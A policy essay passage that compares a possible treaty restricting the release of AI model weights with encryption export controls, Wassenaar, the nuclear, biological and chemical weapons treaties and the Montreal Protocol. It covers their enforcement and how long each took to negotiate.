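Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Like a model's weights, the software is a file that anyone can copy. The United States nevertheless restricted its export for about fifty years, and Diffie and Landau (2000) judge in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the policy worked for forty of those years.

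In those years few companies made encryption, and most software companies sold finished products and kept their source code secret. The law classed encryption as a munition, so an exporter needed a licence naming the customer and might wait months for it. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Building separate strong and weak versions was expensive, so many Americans also got the weaker export version, although no law limited what they could use at home.

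In 1992 the US government agreed to approve some encryption exports quickly if the key was no longer than 40 bits. A personal computer could break such a key in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 56-bit limit of 1998 allowed encryption about 65,000 times harder to break, but by then customers wanted 128 bits. In January 2000 the government largely stopped using key length to decide which exports to approve. The limit rose because of customer demand, whereas a compute threshold for AI would have to fall over time despite pressure from developers, so it would probably be harder to maintain.

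Published code had already undermined the export controls. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy, an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export limit allowed, and copies soon appeared abroad. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, but prosecutors brought no charges. MIT Press printed the source code as a book, in a typeface that was easy to scan, and the government did not challenge it. A large model could not be published this way, because even the four-bit version of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill more than 900 million pages at 3,000 characters a page.

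Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The program was less than four printed pages long. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the licensing rules by two votes to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, that officials had unlimited discretion, and that applicants could not appeal to a judge. Officials had 90 days to decide, but they could refer a case to the President, who had no deadline.

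The court said its ruling was narrow and did not cover all software. The dissenting judge thought most people want encryption code for what it does. That argument applies more strongly to weights, though American lawyers still disagree about whether weights are speech. The ruling set no lasting precedent because the court withdrew it to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then relaxed the rules, and the rehearing never took place.

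Diffie and Landau attribute the US government's retreat from strict export controls on encryption largely to the internet and open-source software. Volunteers around the world wrote programs together, so officials often had no single manufacturer to license. If an American operating system was exported without encryption, foreign programmers could add it. Foreign companies were also competing for customers who wanted good security, and the US military wanted it in the commercial products it bought.

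The current American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, lets people publish encryption source code without a licence and requires them to notify the government only if the cryptography is non-standard. In 2011 the Bureau exempted published ready-to-run programs as well. Visual Compliance's *Publicly available mass market encryption software* quotes the agency's reasoning: no rule restricted making such programs public, and once they were public anyone could download them. That is a good reason not to control exports of something people may lawfully publish, but a treaty on release would make the publication itself unlawful.

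Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, similarly argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that this is why American agencies have imposed few of them. The encryption case supports this for files that are already public, but it is weaker evidence about a rule that developers would have to follow before publishing. One student could write an encryption program, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so governments would have far fewer people to watch. Opinion about the danger of encryption had also changed. In 1996 a National Research Council panel, most of whose members had security clearances, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Governments might try harder to control something they still considered catastrophic.

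### Wassenaar's exemption for public software

During the Cold War, the United States and 16 allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called COCOM. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from December 1995 and covers conventional arms and civilian goods with military uses. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the arrangement has 42 member states, which agree on control lists by consensus and then make their own licensing decisions. It is voluntary, has no formal way to enforce compliance, and does not include China.

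The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) exempts software "in the public domain", including encryption software. It also exempts software on general retail sale, but not encryption software. *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), which describes a European list that draws on Wassenaar's December 2024 edition, records no change to the general notes containing these exemptions. Privacy International's *Open-source software* explains that Wassenaar members consider whether they can effectively control an export before they list it, and that open-source software is very hard to control.

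If members only added powerful models to the list, they would therefore restrict sales of closed weights but leave free downloads unrestricted, as the American rule of January 2025 did. They could write an exception to bring published weights under the controls, but any one member could block it. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a Russian veto stopped several additions in 2025, and that a growing number of states adopted the blocked controls on their own.

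Even an agreed list of export controls can lose support. In 1998 the United States persuaded the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to exempt mass-market encryption only up to 64 bits, and expected them to control anything stronger. After evidence emerged that the United States might be using an intelligence network for commercial spying, European governments decided that their companies needed strong encryption. In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would end controls on encryption exports among its members and close partners.

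### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other parties from acquiring them. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, copied designs for uranium centrifuges at his job in the Netherlands, and his network later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But a buyer still had to build thousands of centrifuges and run them for a long time. Libya had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design but had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003.

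Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can concentrate on nuclear material, measuring how much a plant holds and looking for a shortfall. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. An inventory like this would not detect someone copying a model's weights, because copying leaves the original file unchanged.

Inspectors also missed much of the secret nuclear weapons programme that Iraq ran while party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and uncovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a stronger model agreement that gives inspectors access beyond declared nuclear sites, but each state has to accept it separately.

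The parties to the NPT also struggle to agree on how to develop it. Their May 2026 review conference deadlocked over Iran, after failures in 2015 and 2022 (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). In November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found them still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The NPT stays in force without an agreed conference document, but a treaty on model weights would become obsolete much faster if changing its thresholds required consensus.

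### Biological and chemical weapons

Germs are more like model weights because one sample can grow into a large stock. The Biological Weapons Convention has more than 185 parties but no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, then secretly built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. States negotiated an inspection system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose secrets without catching cheats.

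In 2002 American researchers announced that they had built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, using DNA they had ordered by mail, which showed that a virus can be made without a sample of it. The Australia Group (2026), a group of 42 countries and the European Union, aligns its members' export controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons, but each member still makes its own licensing decisions.

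In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing a paper in an American journal. The paper described how to make bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The government granted the licence and the journal published the paper, so the case shows only that a state can require approval before publication, when a refusal could still prevent the paper's release.

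The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties and much stronger checks. States declare their weapons and relevant factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit them. By July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes. The convention worked less well against undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up its declared stock, but investigators concluded that its air force used sarin and chlorine in later attacks.

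Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site, yet none did so in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared the embarrassment of finding nothing, or retaliatory inspections of their own facilities. AI treaty drafts that rely on challenge inspections could have the same problem.

### How Montreal made joining worthwhile

The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including CFCs, which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Anyone could look up the formulas for CFCs, but making them by the tonne required factories. The protocol banned members from importing CFCs from non-members. It later also banned them from exporting CFCs to non-members and from buying products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these bans by proving that it met the protocol's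 limits.

Suppose a country has 100 equal trading partners, and the affected trade with each is worth 1 unit. Meeting the limits would cost it 30 units more than it would gain from its own restraint. Without trade measures it stays out, however many others join. With them, if *n* partners are members, staying out costs it *n* units of trade. Joining costs 30 units plus its trade with the 100 − *n* non-members. It therefore joins if

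*n* > 30 + (100 − *n*),

or once more than 65 partners are members. The first 65 need some other reason, but after that the remaining countries gain by following.

The Montreal Protocol could take effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it, so countries outside it faced a large bloc from the start. Poorer members got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped with their costs. Cheap substitutes for the chemicals also helped, so trade measures were not the only reason the protocol succeeded.

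An AI treaty could deny chips to non-members in the same way. Under the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members and would normally approve chip sales to one another. That would give a country without its own chip factories a strong reason to join. China would have a weaker reason, because it makes some chips and is trying to make more. Customs officers also could not stop free downloads of model weights at the border the way they could stop refrigerators.

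Countries also had time to correct violations of the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production. Air measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell sharply after Chinese authorities acted. A few years of illegal production slightly delayed the ozone layer's recovery, whereas a dangerous model could spread around the world within days of its release.

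### Years to negotiate, months to catch up

Each period in the table below starts with the first formal talks or the first complete draft. The last column divides that period by seven months, the top of AISI's range for how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking.

| Agreement | Start | Entry into force | Time | Number of seven-month lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | January 1989 | 2 years 1 month | 4 |
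| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | March 1970 | 4 years 7 months | 8 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | March 1975 | 5 years 8 months | 10 |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles | November 1981 | June 1988 | 6 years 7 months | 11 |
| START, on long-range nuclear weapons | June 1982 | December 1994 | 12 years 6 months | 21 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | April 1997 | 17 years 1 month | 29 |

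If governments opened talks on the day a closed model first showed a dangerous ability, and worked as fast as the Montreal negotiators, an open-weight model would have had the same ability for a year and a half before the treaty took effect. This assumes that open-weight models stay seven months behind closed ones. Montreal's time also understates how long agreement took, because states had been discussing the ozone layer since 1982 and had already concluded a framework convention. The table also leaves out treaties that never took effect. A non-binding agreement isn't necessarily quicker, since states needed just over two years to agree on Wassenaar.

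Governments would therefore have to agree on a rule before the dangerous model exists. They have occasionally done this with weapons. In 1995 they adopted a ban on blinding lasers before armies had deployed them widely. The biological and chemical weapons conventions cover agents that nobody has yet invented, because they ban any germ or poison intended as a weapon. The Novichok nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was therefore already illegal, although the parties did not add Novichoks to the list of chemicals subject to inspection until 2019.

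A release treaty could not copy that intent-based definition, because most developers who publish weights do not intend harm. It would have to rely on tests of dangerous abilities. The Montreal Protocol offers a way to keep the details current. If its members cannot reach consensus, they can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds all members without a new ratification.

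An early agreement would be easier in one way, because no company would yet have a finished product to lose, but governments would have to act on a forecast. Scientists warned about CFCs in 1974, and states agreed to limit them only in 1987, two years after researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole. A comparable shock from an open-weight model would probably speed up negotiations, but people would already have copies of the model.

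### Whether arms control is a useful model

In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, Goldstein argues that the history of arms control is an inadequate guide to AI. He draws on a June 2026 report in which Anthropic discussed a verified slowdown in AI development. Anthropic wrote that earlier verification regimes took decades to build and that "we don't have that long". It added that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, that the inputs have many ordinary uses, and that anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. Goldstein considers China an even greater obstacle and thinks it is unlikely to cooperate, but he believes a collective effort may be necessary.

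The point about time is strong, though "decades" includes the years of earlier agreements that built trust. The missile treaty that Anthropic mentioned took less than seven years from formal talks to entry into force. The point about secrecy applies less to the release of model weights, which is usually public. The greater difficulty is that governments can dismantle a missile that inspectors find, but cannot undo a release.

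Scher replies that each part of the MIRI team's treaty has some precedent. States have limited weapons, set up inspectorates, allowed challenge inspections and restricted research. The draft on If Anyone Builds It cites a precedent for most of its articles, including a 1922 naval treaty that listed by name the ships each country had to scrap. Scher takes these cases to show that the proposal isn't absurd, but doesn't claim it would be easy.

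Scher also points out important differences between AI and the technologies covered by earlier agreements. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI, and people do not yet see AI as dangerous in the way they see nerve gas. He roughly estimates that the AI industry is thirty times larger than the CFC market, which was worth about $10 billion. Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in August 2025, though a company's share value is not directly comparable to a market's size. A treaty limited to release would put much less of the industry's money at stake.

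Scher's precedents rebut the claim that AI governance is unthinkable, but they don't show that a treaty's measures would work together. If a treaty depended on six measures, each with an independent 80% chance of working, the chance of all six working would be only about 26%. Several of the precedents also had serious failures, including Iraq's secret programme and Syria's attacks.

The nuclear comparison works best for AI chips, which are scarce enough for governments to track. Just Security finds that export controls on chipmaking equipment still cause meaningful costs and delays, although they can no longer decide who leads in AI. The comparison is weaker for downloadable model weights, because each additional bomb requires more uranium or plutonium, while people who download a model don't need the chips that trained it.

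Unpublished weights are like a dangerous germ in a laboratory, since one stolen copy can become thousands and the best protection is to keep it from getting out. Once a developer publishes the weights, they are better compared to encryption or to copyrighted files, which people still copy without permission even though treaties oblige most governments to act against it.
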